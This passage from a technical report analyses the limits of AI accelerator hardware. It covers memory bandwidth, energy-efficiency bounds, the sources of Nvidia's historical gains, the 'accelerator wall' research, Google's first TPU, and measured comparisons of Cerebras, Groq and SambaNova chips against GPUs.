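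Chen attributes the gap to the time the CPU takes to start each small program on the GPU. Recording the whole sequence once and replaying it made the H100 1.26 times as fast, which closed less than a third of the gap, so there must be other causes. Commercial serving software already uses this technique, and better software can probably close more of the gap. A new chip with faster memory would need equally good software to show its advantage.

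Communication becomes the bottleneck when many chips share a model. Davies and colleagues consider 128 chips that each read 4 terabytes a second and together run a 70-billion-weight model:

1. Reading 70 gigabytes at the combined rate takes 0.14 milliseconds.
2. The chips exchange partial results three times in each of the model's 80 layers. At 1.5 microseconds each time, this adds 0.36 milliseconds.
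3. The total is 0.5 milliseconds, or about 2,000 tokens a second.

Infinitely fast memory would raise this only 1.4 times, to 2,800 tokens a second. Reaching 10,000 would require each exchange to take less than 0.42 microseconds, even if reading from memory took no time. Davies and colleagues think speeds of this order will need smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms. Hardware designers cannot reach such speeds alone, which is a good argument for co-design.

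The law also applies to energy. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) reports that specialised circuits make some calculations 10 to 1,000 times as efficient, but that in most CPU programs the memory system uses more energy than the processor. In those programs, even a processor that used no energy would cut the combined total by less than half.

The limit is looser for decoding on a GPU. An H100 reading from HBM at full speed spends 80 to 180 watts on those reads, at 3 to 6.6 pJ per bit. Golden and colleagues found that Nvidia's GPUs draw 45% to 60% of their rated power during decoding, which is 315 to 420 watts for an H100. A chip that read the same data from the same memory and used no other energy would be about two to five times as efficient. Any larger gain would require reading fewer bits or using less energy per bit.

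### How far conventional chips can go

According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 running at full speed and full power uses more than 100 million times as much energy for each 8-bit operation.

Most of that gap is out of reach for conventional chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much of it engineers could close. CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips. They added up two costs:

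- **Switching transistors.** A transistor needs 10 to several hundred times Landauer's minimum to switch reliably, and a 4-bit operation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches.
- **Charging wires.** The energy depends on the wires' length, their capacitance and the square of the voltage. They assumed that voltage could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100 when both are converted to the same number format. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

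If 16-bit efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take 16 years, and GPUs would reach the limit around 2038. Physics therefore allows a step change in arithmetic, but not many. Ten years of improvement at that rate is a 29-fold gain, and two such gains would multiply efficiency by about 840, which is near the top of the range.

The estimate counts only wires within the arithmetic unit, so it also leaves out the energy of reading external memory. If everything in an H100 except its HBM reads became 200 times as efficient, its power at full speed would fall from 700 watts to between 80 and 180. The whole chip would be only four to eight times as efficient, which equals four to six years of the trend. Designers would have to improve memory by a similar factor to get the rest of the gain.

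Ho and colleagues' figure is a limit on today's kind of chip, and a radically different chip could exceed it. They excluded analogue and optical computing, calculation inside memory, and reversible circuits, which recover energy instead of releasing it as heat.

People usually cite the human brain as evidence that much more efficient hardware is possible, but the number of operations it performs is very uncertain, and brain cells don't perform 8-bit multiplications. Lee and Bruck put its power at about 20 watts and its speed at 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would make it roughly 18,000 times as efficient as an H100 on 8-bit numbers and ten times as efficient as Ho's central estimate for conventional chips. If the brain performed the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would be only 18 times as efficient as the H100, well within the range that Ho's team thinks conventional chips can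 reach.

The brain's layout is better evidence of what hardware could achieve than its operation count. The brain stores information where it uses it, so it avoids most of the long-distance data movement that dominates decoding. It also runs only one "model" for one user, whereas a data-centre chip can share each memory read among many users and must also run future models.

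## Where past gains in chip performance came from

The peak speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips rose 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024, and the company credits better manufacturing with a factor of only 3. But two researchers at Princeton who studied other specialised chips found that most of the gain came from better and more numerous transistors, and very little from design. If Nvidia's account holds for the next decade, better designs could keep AI chips improving after progress in manufacturing slows, but if the Princeton account holds, progress in specialised chips will slow too.

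### Nvidia's account of its own chips

Dally splits the 5,000-fold gain into five factors, which multiply to 4,800. The last column gives the steady yearly gain that would compound to each factor over 12 years.

| Source of the gain | Factor, 2012–2024 | Equivalent yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number (from 32 to 4) | 32 | 33% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 23% |
| Manufacturing (from 28 to 4 nanometres) | 3 | 10% |
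| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 6% |
| Larger chips | 2 | 6% |
| **Total speed per chip** | about 5,000 | 103% |
| **Total energy efficiency** | 1,250 | 81% |

Using fewer bits helped most because a multiplication circuit has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its energy use grows with the square of the number of bits. Dally (2026), in a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, counts a fourfold saving for the step from 32 bits to 16 and another for the step to 8. For the total to be 32, the step to 4 bits can have added only a factor of 2. According to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026), graphics hardware already had 16-bit numbers in the mid-1990s, and Nvidia dropped them around 2003 and brought them back in 2016 for neural networks.

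The factor for skipping zeros applies only to networks in which two of every four weights have been deleted. The factor for larger chips comes from Blackwell. Dally concedes that calling Blackwell one GPU is a bit of a cheat, because it joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the factory's equipment can print.

These factors fit the gain in speed better than the gain in efficiency. A second piece of silicon roughly doubles the power along with the speed, so it shouldn't count towards efficiency. The other four factors multiply to 2,400, almost twice the 1,250 that Dally reports, so some of them must overstate the energy saved.

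### What instructions still cost

Complex instructions helped because they spread the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. Dally puts that overhead at about 30 picojoules on a 45-nanometre process. The last column below shows how much more efficient each operation would be without that overhead.

| Instruction | Arithmetic | Overhead | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Gain from removing it |
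|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-and-add | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 20 times | 21-fold |
| Four multiply-and-adds | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 5 times | 6-fold |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 27% | 1.27-fold |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 30 pJ | 19% | 1.19-fold |

Dally's slides give the overhead for the two matrix instructions as 22% and 16%, which doesn't match the energies listed beside them. The percentages are close to the overhead's share of the total energy (21% and 16%), so the slide probably mixes two definitions, but the conclusion is the same under either one.

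The 16-bit matrix instruction uses 140 picojoules to perform 64 multiply-and-adds, or about 2.2 picojoules each. Performing each one with a separate instruction would take 31.5 picojoules, about 14 times as much, which is close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

The table also shows that the two largest factors depended on each other. By Horowitz's figures, a 32-bit multiply-and-add takes 4.6 picojoules and a 16-bit one takes 1.5. With 30 picojoules of overhead on each, halving the bits would have cut the total only from 34.6 to 31.5 picojoules, a 9% reduction, plus a little more from fetching smaller numbers. Shorter formats produced large gains because Nvidia also changed the instructions and researchers changed how they trained networks to cope with the rounding. The factor of 32 is therefore a result of co-design, and the line between "formats" and "instructions" is somewhat arbitrary.

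In the Singapore talk, Dally put the instruction overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so a rival chip would gain a factor of about 1.1 by eliminating instructions altogether. Nvidia has an interest in a low figure, but even older, less favourable figures imply a gain of no more than 1.3. These estimates cover only the energy used to issue instructions to busy arithmetic units. GPUs also waste energy when those units wait for data, and a rival could still do better there.

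### What Dally expects next

In his 2024 slides, Dally forecast a further 10-fold gain in efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement, and another 10- to 100-fold from more efficient models, but gave no dates. On the past trend, the 10-fold gain from hardware would take about four years, so it would continue the trend rather than be a step change.

By 2026 Dally was saying that "some of the easy things have been mined" and that going below 4 bits would be harder, though there was still "room for a bunch of doublings". Dally argued that formats could go well below 4 bits, and that clever coding can even store a value in less than one bit on average, but Epoch AI sees little or no room below 4 bits. If chips went from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, and each step doubled efficiency as the last one did, the two steps together would equal a little over two years of the trend.

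Dally's forecast for memory is more promising. At a conference in March 2026, he said that Nvidia is exploring memory stacked directly on top of the GPU, which should provide ten times the bandwidth for the same power (Computer Weekly, *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*, 2026). That would be eight years of progress in bandwidth at once. This is a supplier's projection for a product that doesn't exist yet, but it is the only item on Dally's list that comes close to a step change.

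Dally also hopes to run fairly large models at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second for one user, compared with about 250 on Blackwell. This would require cutting the delay in each router between chips to under 50 nanoseconds. The target is at least consistent with a 128-chip example from Davies and colleagues, which allows 420 nanoseconds for each exchange at 10,000 tokens a second.

### Separating design from transistors

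Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, asked how much of a specialised chip's improvement would remain if its designers had never received better transistors. They called the answer the chip specialisation return:

chip specialisation return = gain in performance ÷ gain expected from the transistors alone

If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one, and its transistors alone should have made it five times as fast, the return is 2. A return of 1 means the new design uses its transistors no better than the old one did.

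The difficult part is the expected gain. Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimated it from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs, in three steps:

1. They estimated how many transistors fit on a chip from its area and manufacturing process. The number grows more slowly than density alone would suggest, because designers struggle to fill large chips. Ten times the room yields about 7.5 times the transistors.
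2. They used the chip's power limit and clock speed to estimate how many of those transistors can work at once.
3. They applied published equations for the speed and energy use of transistors on each process.

In one model, a very large 5-nanometre chip could do about 1,000 times the work of a small 45-nanometre one if power were unlimited, but only about 300 times with an 800-watt limit.

The method holds designers to a demanding standard, because it assumes that a chip with ten times the usable transistors should do ten times the work. Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledge that even keeping the return constant takes new programming tools and designs, so engineers can still have made progress when the return is flat.

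### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the clearest test because its calculation never changes. Miners repeatedly compute a function called SHA-256 on slightly different inputs until the output meets a target. They began with CPUs, moved to GPUs, then to FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture), and soon afterwards to ASICs.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff measured how many of these calculations each chip performs per second for each square millimetre of silicon. The best ASICs beat their baseline CPU, an AMD Athlon 64, by a factor of about 600,000. The gain came in two very different parts:

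- The first ASICs were about 1,000 times as good as the CPU. They used a 130-nanometre process that was already about a decade old, so nearly all of this must have come from specialisation.
- Later ASICs improved on the first ones by almost 600-fold. Better transistors account for about 300 of that, which leaves a return of about 2.

A 1,000-fold jump equals about 12 years of Dally's efficiency trend, and it was possible because of CPU overhead. In his 2023 slides, Dally puts the energy of a single instruction on a phone-class CPU at 250 picojoules, although the 16-bit addition it performs needs only 0.03. A circuit that only computes SHA-256 avoids almost all of that overhead. AI chips can't repeat the jump because matrix instructions have already removed most of the overhead from GPUs.

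Much of the 300-fold gain from transistors came from catching up. Mining companies moved from a 110-nanometre process to a 28-nanometre one in 15 months, using manufacturing technology that the rest of the industry had taken many years to develop. No AI company can do the same today, because Nvidia's chips are already close to the leading edge.

After the early burst, designers of mining chips found little to add. One technique, ASICBoost, gave a one-time improvement of 20%. Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines* reports that mining chips have used mostly the same blueprint since 2014 and that the largest efficiency gains came from chip manufacturing. The first mining ASIC, in 2013, used 6,000 joules per trillion calculations. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Unveils S23 Bitcoin Miner Touting 9.5 J/TH Efficiency* (2025) reports 9.5 joules for a machine announced 12 years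 later. That is a 630-fold improvement, or about 1.7-fold a year. Even with hardly any design progress, mining chips improved quickly while better factories were available to make them.

### Graphics, video and neural networks

Graphics chips followed much the same pattern. Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared GPUs on 24 popular games. In the five games they report in detail, frame rates rose four- to sixfold over six years, but the specialisation return was only 0.95 to 1.44. Over the longer period from 65-nanometre to 16-nanometre chips, frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold and the return was between 1.0 and 1.6. The first design on each new process usually used its transistors less effectively than the last design on the old one, and later designs recovered the loss.

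Video-decoding chips became up to 64 times as fast and 34 times as energy-efficient. Yet the return on the best of them was below 1, because one of the fastest had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest.

Neural networks were the exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff examined FPGA designs, published over about four years, for running two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. Performance rose 24-fold on AlexNet and 9-fold on VGG-16, and the specialisation return reached about 6 on both. All the FPGAs came from two manufacturing generations, so better transistors could explain only part of the gain. One team used the Winograd transform, which reduces the number of multiplications in small image filters. But the fastest designs led because they used more of the chip, not because their specialisation return was higher.

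Fuchs and Wentzlaff see a paradox in these results. The calculations that suit a specialised chip are stable, well studied and easy to run in parallel, but designers soon run out of ways to improve chips for them. They wrote on SIGARCH's blog that gains from optimisation do not recur.

### How the projected limits have fared

The "accelerator wall" is the best performance that a specialised chip could reach once transistors stop improving. Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last process, extended the trend of the best chips to that point, and obtained the following room for improvement:

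| Chips | Further gain in performance | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Video-decoding ASICs | 3- to 130-fold | 1.2- to 14-fold |
| Graphics GPUs | 1.4- to 2.5-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Neural-network FPGAs | 2.1- to 3.4-fold | 2.7- to 3.5-fold |
| Bitcoin ASICs | 2- to 20-fold | 1.4- to 5-fold |

Their premise failed, since factories went on to make chips at 3 nanometres and below. Bitcoin mining has also passed the ceiling they projected, of 24 to 82 billion calculations per joule. Bitmain's 2025 machine reaches 105 billion. That is only 28% above the upper figure, so although the estimate was not a true limit, it was quite a good forecast of mining efficiency six years later.

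The neural-network limit is a worse guide to AI. Its upper value is 112 billion operations per joule, while an H100 at its peak 8-bit speed and full power performs about 2,800 billion. This doesn't refute the projection, which was for FPGAs, and the H100 figure uses peak speed, which is usually higher than measured speed. But AI moved to other chips and shorter number formats. The projection extended the trend for one kind of chip, so it could not capture a gain from switching to another.

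*Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026) extended the work to eight future manufacturing generations. It found that for chips to keep improving as they have in the past, their area would have to grow at least 78-fold between today's 3-nanometre process and a 0.18-nanometre one, and their manufacturing cost at least 117-fold. No one will build such chips, so on this model past gains cannot continue without new design ideas. Yu and Wentzlaff suggest, among other things, making accelerators slightly less specialised so that several tasks can share the same silicon.

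### A new design on an old process

*Defying Moore*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, makes the most optimistic case for gains from chip design. It estimates that AI gains little from newer manufacturing processes. In its simulations, a chip made on an old process outperforms Nvidia's GPUs made on newer ones.

The first estimate uses Amdahl's law. It divides a program's running time into three shares, limited by arithmetic (r_c), by memory bandwidth (r_bw) and by delays (r_l), and asks how much a newer process speeds up each:

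speedup = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

For a language model, the article assumes that 64% of the time is limited by arithmetic, 26% by memory and 10% by delays. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres fits 6.7 times as many circuits in the same area and runs them 2.2 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5-fold. Work limited by delays speeds up about 2.6-fold. Work limited by memory doesn't speed up at all, because a 12-nanometre chip can use the same memory. The overall speedup is 1 / (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.039), or 2.9-fold. On the same assumptions, going from 7 to 3 nanometres gives a 1.45-fold speedup.

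Memory therefore limits the figure of 2.9 more than transistors do, since even infinitely fast arithmetic would have raised it only to 3.3. The article calls 2.9 the best case, which is slightly too strong. In its own measurements of the language model BERT on Nvidia's V100, a real 12-nanometre chip, the arithmetic share is 72%, for which the formula gives 3.2. For a speech-recognition model with an 80% share, it gives about 4.5. Single-user decoding, by contrast, would gain almost nothing from the newer process.

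The article tested the formula by predicting how much faster an A100 is than a V100. The formula predicted a speedup of 2.3 for BERT, against a measured 2.1, and 2.0 for an image network, against 1.7. It was much less accurate for a recommendation model, predicting 1.8 against a measured 1.2. The test supports the way the formula combines the three shares, but not the assumption that newer factories contribute nothing to memory bandwidth.

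### The Galileo simulation

Galileo, the simulated chip, consists of up to several thousand simple cores, each with its own small memory. Small helper processors send data to the cores before the cores request it, and can send one copy to many cores at once. The design omits the GPU's large register files and its hardware for managing thousands of threads.

These changes aim to reduce the time a GPU's arithmetic units are idle. When an A100 trains the image network ResNet-50, convolution takes only 31% of the running time. Batch normalisation takes half. It rescales the numbers between layers and does little arithmetic relative to the amount of data it moves.

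| | Galileo G7 against A100 | Galileo G5 against H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 12 nm against 7 nm | 12 nm against 5 nm |
| Chip area | 498 against 840 mm² | 830 against 840 mm² |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 324 against 312 | 590 against 756 |
| Memory | 16 against 40 GB | 32 against 80 GB |
| Speed in inference | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Speed in training | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
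| Energy efficiency in inference | 7 times | 3.8 times |

If a real chip achieved this, the sevenfold gain in efficiency over the A100 would equal almost six years of progress at 16 bits, and the 3.8-fold gain over the H100 about four. This is compatible with Dally's figures, which leave a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3 to gain from instructions, because Dally's table describes a matrix multiplication running at full speed. Galileo gains mostly by keeping its arithmetic units busy and accessing external memory less often.

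Several assumptions favour Galileo. Its clock runs at 2.4 gigahertz on the older process, while the article lists both GPUs at 1.4. At the GPUs' clock speed, the G5's peak would drop from 590 to about 340 trillion operations a second, less than half the H100's, and its lead would probably disappear. The efficiency figures also depend on the simulation's estimate of power. The G5 and the H100 are both rated at 350 watts, but to be 1.4 times as fast and 3.8 times as efficient, the G5 would have to draw little more than a third of the H100's power in practice. The comparison also uses simulated speeds for Galileo but measured speeds for the GPUs, which reflect the delays and imperfect software of real machines.

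The tests also leave out generating long answers with a language model, the work that matters most today. They come from MLPerf, a standard set of benchmarks, and the only language model among them is BERT, which reads a whole text at once. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would fit on one H100 but would need three G5s, which would have to communicate, and the simulation covers only single machines.

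The G5 lost to the H100 in training BERT. *Defying Moore* attributes this to the H100's automatic use of 8-bit numbers, which a 12-nanometre chip could also adopt, and cites a 6.7-fold speedup over the A100. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because software improved too. According to Dally's slides, software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster over the same period, which leaves a factor of about 2.7 for the new chip. A new design would have to match years of such tuning, and *Defying Moore* describes software as a significant hurdle.

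### What the simulation means for export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment, design software and factories for making them. *Defying Moore* says that in practice the restrictions cover chips at least as capable as the A100 and manufacturing processes of 7 nanometres or below. It argues that if a specialised 12-nanometre chip can match a 5-nanometre GPU, the controls will hold China back less than their supporters expect.

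The argument is somewhat persuasive for any country that can design such a chip and manufacture it at home. It is weaker for one that needs foreign factories, because the rules, according to the article, depend partly on a chip's peak speed per square millimetre. By the article's specifications, the G7 performs 1.26 trillion 8-bit operations a second per square millimetre and the A100 0.74. A rule that covers the A100 on this measure would therefore cover the G7 too, even though the G7 uses an older process. Galileo also needs HBM, which is hard to make.

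The comparison is also out of date. Nvidia's B200 has a peak of 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 5,000 trillion if operations skipped because they involve zeros are not counted, against 1,180 trillion for the G5. *Defying Moore* acknowledges that it is harder to compensate through design as the rival chip gains more transistors. A country limited to 12-nanometre chips could still use more of them, but it would need more electricity, more memory and faster links between the chips.

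### Why the accounts differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how mature the applications were. Specialised chips for graphics and video decoding had existed for years when Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied them, and Bitcoin's hash function left little to improve. Neural networks in 2012 ran on a GPU built for graphics and scientific computing. It used 32-bit numbers, which the networks didn't need, and an instruction for every few operations, so Nvidia had a lot of waste to remove. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's FPGA results support this explanation.

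The accounts also define "process" differently. Dally counts only the improvement in performance per watt, which gives a factor of 3 from 28 to 4 nanometres. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also count the increase in transistors, so if a chip has ten times as many multipliers, they attribute most of the gain to manufacturing. *Defying Moore* counts the speedup of a whole program, which memory limits. Its underlying table agrees fairly well with Dally, with the power of a circuit falling by a factor of 3 between 16 and 3 nanometres.

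Nvidia's own chips show how much the definition matters. Epoch AI reports that an H100 is 59 times as fast with 8-bit integers on its tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Its ordinary 32-bit speed is therefore about 68 trillion operations a second, 17 times that of the K20X of 2012. That allows a second way of dividing the 1,000-fold gain between those two chips:

| Source of the gain, 2012–2022 | Dally's factors | Using ordinary 32-bit speed |
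|---|---|---|
| Formats, matrix instructions and skipped zeros | 400 | 59 |
| Everything else | 2.5 | 17 |

The factor of 17 overstates manufacturing's contribution because it also includes higher power and better general design, while Dally's 2.5 understates it. Other evidence supports the smaller estimate for AI features. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that 16-bit speed increased roughly tenfold through hardware support for 16-bit numbers and then tensor cores. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which studied 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, could explain almost all progress by the size of transistors and the number of cores. However, it measured ordinary 32-bit speed, which leaves out the changes that Dally credits most.

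On either division, specialising GPUs for AI gave a gain of between 59-fold and 400-fold in ten years. The gain came from separate improvements, most of which Nvidia can't make again. The bits per number can halve only twice more before reaching one, and the overhead of instructions is nearly gone. Skipping more than half of the multiplications is possible in principle, but Dally warns that it breaks up the regular patterns that make GPUs efficient.

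If those sources stopped producing gains and manufacturing kept its past pace, GPU efficiency would grow by about 10% a year, close to the 8% at which CPUs were improving when GPUs overtook them. By the formula for a chip that stays in use for four years, a rival would then need only a 1.2-fold lead. That lead would have to come from something other than number formats and instructions, most likely from improving memory or the links between chips, or from reducing the time that arithmetic units spend waiting.

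## Measured comparisons of finished chips

Google's first TPU was about 15 times as fast as an Nvidia GPU of the same period. Newer chips from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova have answered a single user two to four times as fast as Nvidia's H100. However, modelling of larger workloads suggests that much of this advantage disappears when the chips serve many users or when an AI model has to be split across many chips.

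### Google's first TPU

In 2013 Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. It decided to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and began using it in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip.

The core of the chip is a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours on every tick of the clock. It multiplies matrices in five steps:

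1. The chip loads a block of 65,536 weights into the grid, one in each cell, where they stay.
2. Inputs enter from the left, one number per row, with each row starting one tick after the row above.
3. Each cell multiplies the input it receives by its own weight and adds the product to a running sum from the cell above.
4. The cell passes the input on to the right and the new sum downwards.
5. A sum that has passed through all 256 cells of a column is complete, and leaves at the bottom.

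The chip therefore reads each input once and uses it 256 times, and it passes unfinished sums down the grid without storing them. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) notes that each cell is little more than a multiplier and adder with some logic to store and forward data, so more of them fit in the same area than in a GPU.

The design's weakness is the time the grid spends waiting for weights. The first TPU read 34 gigabytes a second from external memory, so fetching a block of weights took about 1,350 ticks, while processing each set of 256 inputs took only one. With a batch of 200, the grid could be busy at most 15% of the time. Jouppi and colleagues measured 13% on Google's most popular type of network.

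A larger grid would have slightly reduced performance. One of Google's networks used matrices of 600 by 600, which a 256-wide grid covers in nine blocks, taking 18 microseconds. A 512-wide grid needs only four blocks, but each takes four times as long to load, so the total is 32 microseconds.

### An easy rival

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU on six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work. On average, weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. The TPU was no faster than the GPU on one language network, but it was 60 times as fast on a network that the GPU ran more slowly than the CPU did.

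The paper's best-known claim, that the TPU did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt, excludes the host server's power. With the server included, the TPU did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU. The lead over the GPU equals about four and a half years of progress at the rate Nvidia's efficiency has improved, which includes gains from smaller number formats.

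The K80 was easy to beat because it had no tensor cores. Its peak was 2.8 trillion floating-point operations a second, compared with 92 trillion 8-bit integer operations for the TPU. Google also ran the K80 below its top clock speed to limit its servers' power and cooling needs, and excluded Nvidia's newer Maxwell chips because their internal memory lacked error protection. These choices were reasonable for a company running thousands of servers, but they made the TPU's lead larger than it would have been against the best available GPU.

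Part of the TPU's lead also came from a strict time limit. Google's developers wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds, which restricted the GPU to batches of 16 and 37% of its possible throughput. Under that limit, the TPU was 17 times as fast as the GPU on the most popular network. With batches of 64, the GPU took 8.3 milliseconds, and the TPU was six to eight times as fast.

Tensor cores gave Nvidia's V100 of 2017 a higher peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic than the first TPU had in 8-bit arithmetic, though the V100 was a larger chip and used more power. The first TPU therefore shows what a specialised chip could gain over a GPU not yet adapted to neural networks, an opportunity that no longer exists.

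In simulations by the TPU's designers, a faster clock made almost no difference on average. But giving the TPU the same type of memory as the K80 would have made it 1.9 to 3.2 times as fast, with about 10% more silicon and 5% more power per server.

### Three ways to avoid waiting for memory

Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova all tried to reduce the time spent waiting for data, which limits decoding speed. On Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, data can travel between many small cores without leaving the silicon. The memory on its current chip has a combined bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second, over 6,000 times the H100's.

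Groq's chip has only on-chip memory and no caches. Its compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions, decides in advance when each piece of data will move, so the chip always takes the same time to run a program and needs little circuitry for handling delays.

SambaNova's chip is a grid of computing units and memory units that software can rearrange to suit each model. The output of one step can pass directly to the next without going through external memory. Unlike the other two, the chip keeps a model's weights in external memory. This memory holds 64 gigabytes and has a bandwidth of about 2 terabytes a second, which is lower than an H100's.

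Golden and colleagues, from Harvard and Meta, compared these three designs with five others: Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300X, Google's TPU v5e and Intel's first-generation Gaudi. They had direct access to the GPUs, one Cerebras CS-3 system and one Groq rack of 72 chips, and rented the TPU and Gaudi from cloud companies. They could use SambaNova's SN-40 only through its online service, so they measured power on an older model, the SN-30.

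The methods for measuring power also differed. The GPU figures came from the GPUs' own readings, while the Cerebras figure is the total power from nine units that supply the whole system, so it probably includes cooling and losses in the power supply. Groq's figures came from its compiler and a software tool, and the TPU had no power figures.

### Fast answers for one user

The clearest results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, at a low batch size. Power figures are shares of each system's rated maximum.

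| Platform | Time per token, relative to H100 | Idle power | Power during decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100% | 20% | 45–60% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 23% | 80% | 100% |
| Groq | 30% | – | – |
| SambaNova (SN-40 for speed, SN-30 for power) | 49% | 40% | 75% |
| AMD MI300X | – | 20% | 80% |
| Intel Gaudi (first generation) | – | 30% | 45–60% |

Cerebras was 4.4 times as fast as the H100, Groq 3.3 times and SambaNova 2.1 times. If decoding speed grew at the past rate of memory bandwidth in Nvidia's GPUs, a 4.4-fold gain would take about five years. Cerebras's CS-3 is two years newer than the H100, so its net lead is about three years. That lead is substantial, but the speedup is small given that the CS-3 has 6,000 times the H100's memory bandwidth, because other delays limit speed once reading memory takes almost no time.

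A Cerebras wafer also has about seven times the area of eight H100s. One user's request cannot keep all of that silicon busy, so the result is weak evidence of how many users a wafer could serve.

The Groq and SambaNova speeds are less certain because Golden and colleagues measured them through the companies' online services. Network delays and queues may have made the chips look slower than they are. The results may also flatter the chips, because a customer cannot see how many of them share the work or whether the company uses shortcuts, such as having a smaller model draft the answer for the larger one to check.

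In tests of single operations, Groq's chip multiplied matrices 14 times as fast as an H100 and calculated reciprocal square roots, a small step in many networks, 300 times as fast. On such a small job, a GPU probably spends most of its time starting up. Groq's power draw during matrix multiplication was up to 19 times that of other platforms, so its speed may not have saved any energy.

### Larger batches and larger models

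Golden and colleagues had to model large batches because their software for the CS-3 and Groq systems could not change the batch size. They calculated speed and energy per token for Llama 3.1 70B with a context of 128,000 tokens, and looked for platforms that no other beat on both measures. Cerebras was the best choice at small batch sizes. As batches grew, SambaNova, AMD's MI300X, the H100 and the TPU replaced it, first in prefill and later in decode.

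Groq was not among the best choices even when serving a single request, because of the delays between its hundreds of chips. Cerebras faces more competition as models grow. For a model with 405 billion weights, the H100 and MI300X were already among the best choices for a single request.

These results are plausible because they follow from the chips' memory capacities, but they are calculations, and the software of a real service could change the ranking. They also compare Cerebras with GPUs that Nvidia has since replaced twice. The main finding is probably still correct: the best chip for a customer who wants the fastest answer can be a poor choice for one who wants the most answers per unit of energy.

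### The energy cost of waiting

According to their specification sheets, the CS-3 delivers 1.85 times as much peak arithmetic per watt as the H100. That is a little under two years of progress in efficiency at 16 bits, which is about the difference in age between the two products.

The CS-3's high idle power can cancel this gain if the system is often idle. If it uses 80% of its maximum power when idle and 100% when working, a system that is busy 34% of the time uses about 2.6 times as much energy per token as one that is always busy. Golden and colleagues estimate that at this level of use, it only matches the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. The bank in the earlier example, which kept its specialised machine busy 30% of the time, would have used less energy with GPUs.

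The first TPU also wasted power when lightly loaded. At 10% load it used 88% of its full power, compared with 66% for the K80 and 56% for the CPU. Jouppi and colleagues blamed the 15-month schedule, which left no time to add energy-saving features. High idle power is therefore partly due to the product being new, and later generations may reduce it. A company with enough users can also avoid most of the waste by keeping its chips busy.

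*The xPU-athalon* reports that moving a byte 161 millimetres across a Cerebras wafer takes about 34,000 times less energy than sending it between H100s, which is hard to believe. If wires on the wafer used 0.2 picojoules per bit per millimetre, as wires inside a memory chip do, that ratio would mean an H100 sending data at its full 900 gigabytes a second draws eight megawatts. The test probably moved so little data that the fixed power of the GPU's links accounted for most of the measured energy. The printed formula for energy also divides power by time instead of multiplying them. Communication within a wafer should still save energy, but by a much smaller factor.

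### Software that is not ready

Golden and colleagues found that the hardest part of their study was getting models to run at all. PyTorch has more than 3,000 operators, the basic functions from which programmers build a model. SambaNova and Groq each supported a few hundred. The operators missing on the Groq rack included PyTorch's standard functions for matrix multiplication and attention, which account for most of the computation in a language model.

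Preparing a model to run also took up to 5,000 times as long as on a GPU. On Groq it could take over an hour and a quarter, and the time grew with the number of chips. This delay would hardly matter to a company that runs one model for months, but it would be unworkable for a researcher who changes the model several times a day.

The worst case was a Llama model on nine Groq racks. Getting it to run took about a year and a half of coordination, with repeated compiler problems, and in the end only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked. Groq's online service ran newer Llama models throughout the study, so the chip was capable of the work, but outsiders could not program it without the company's help.

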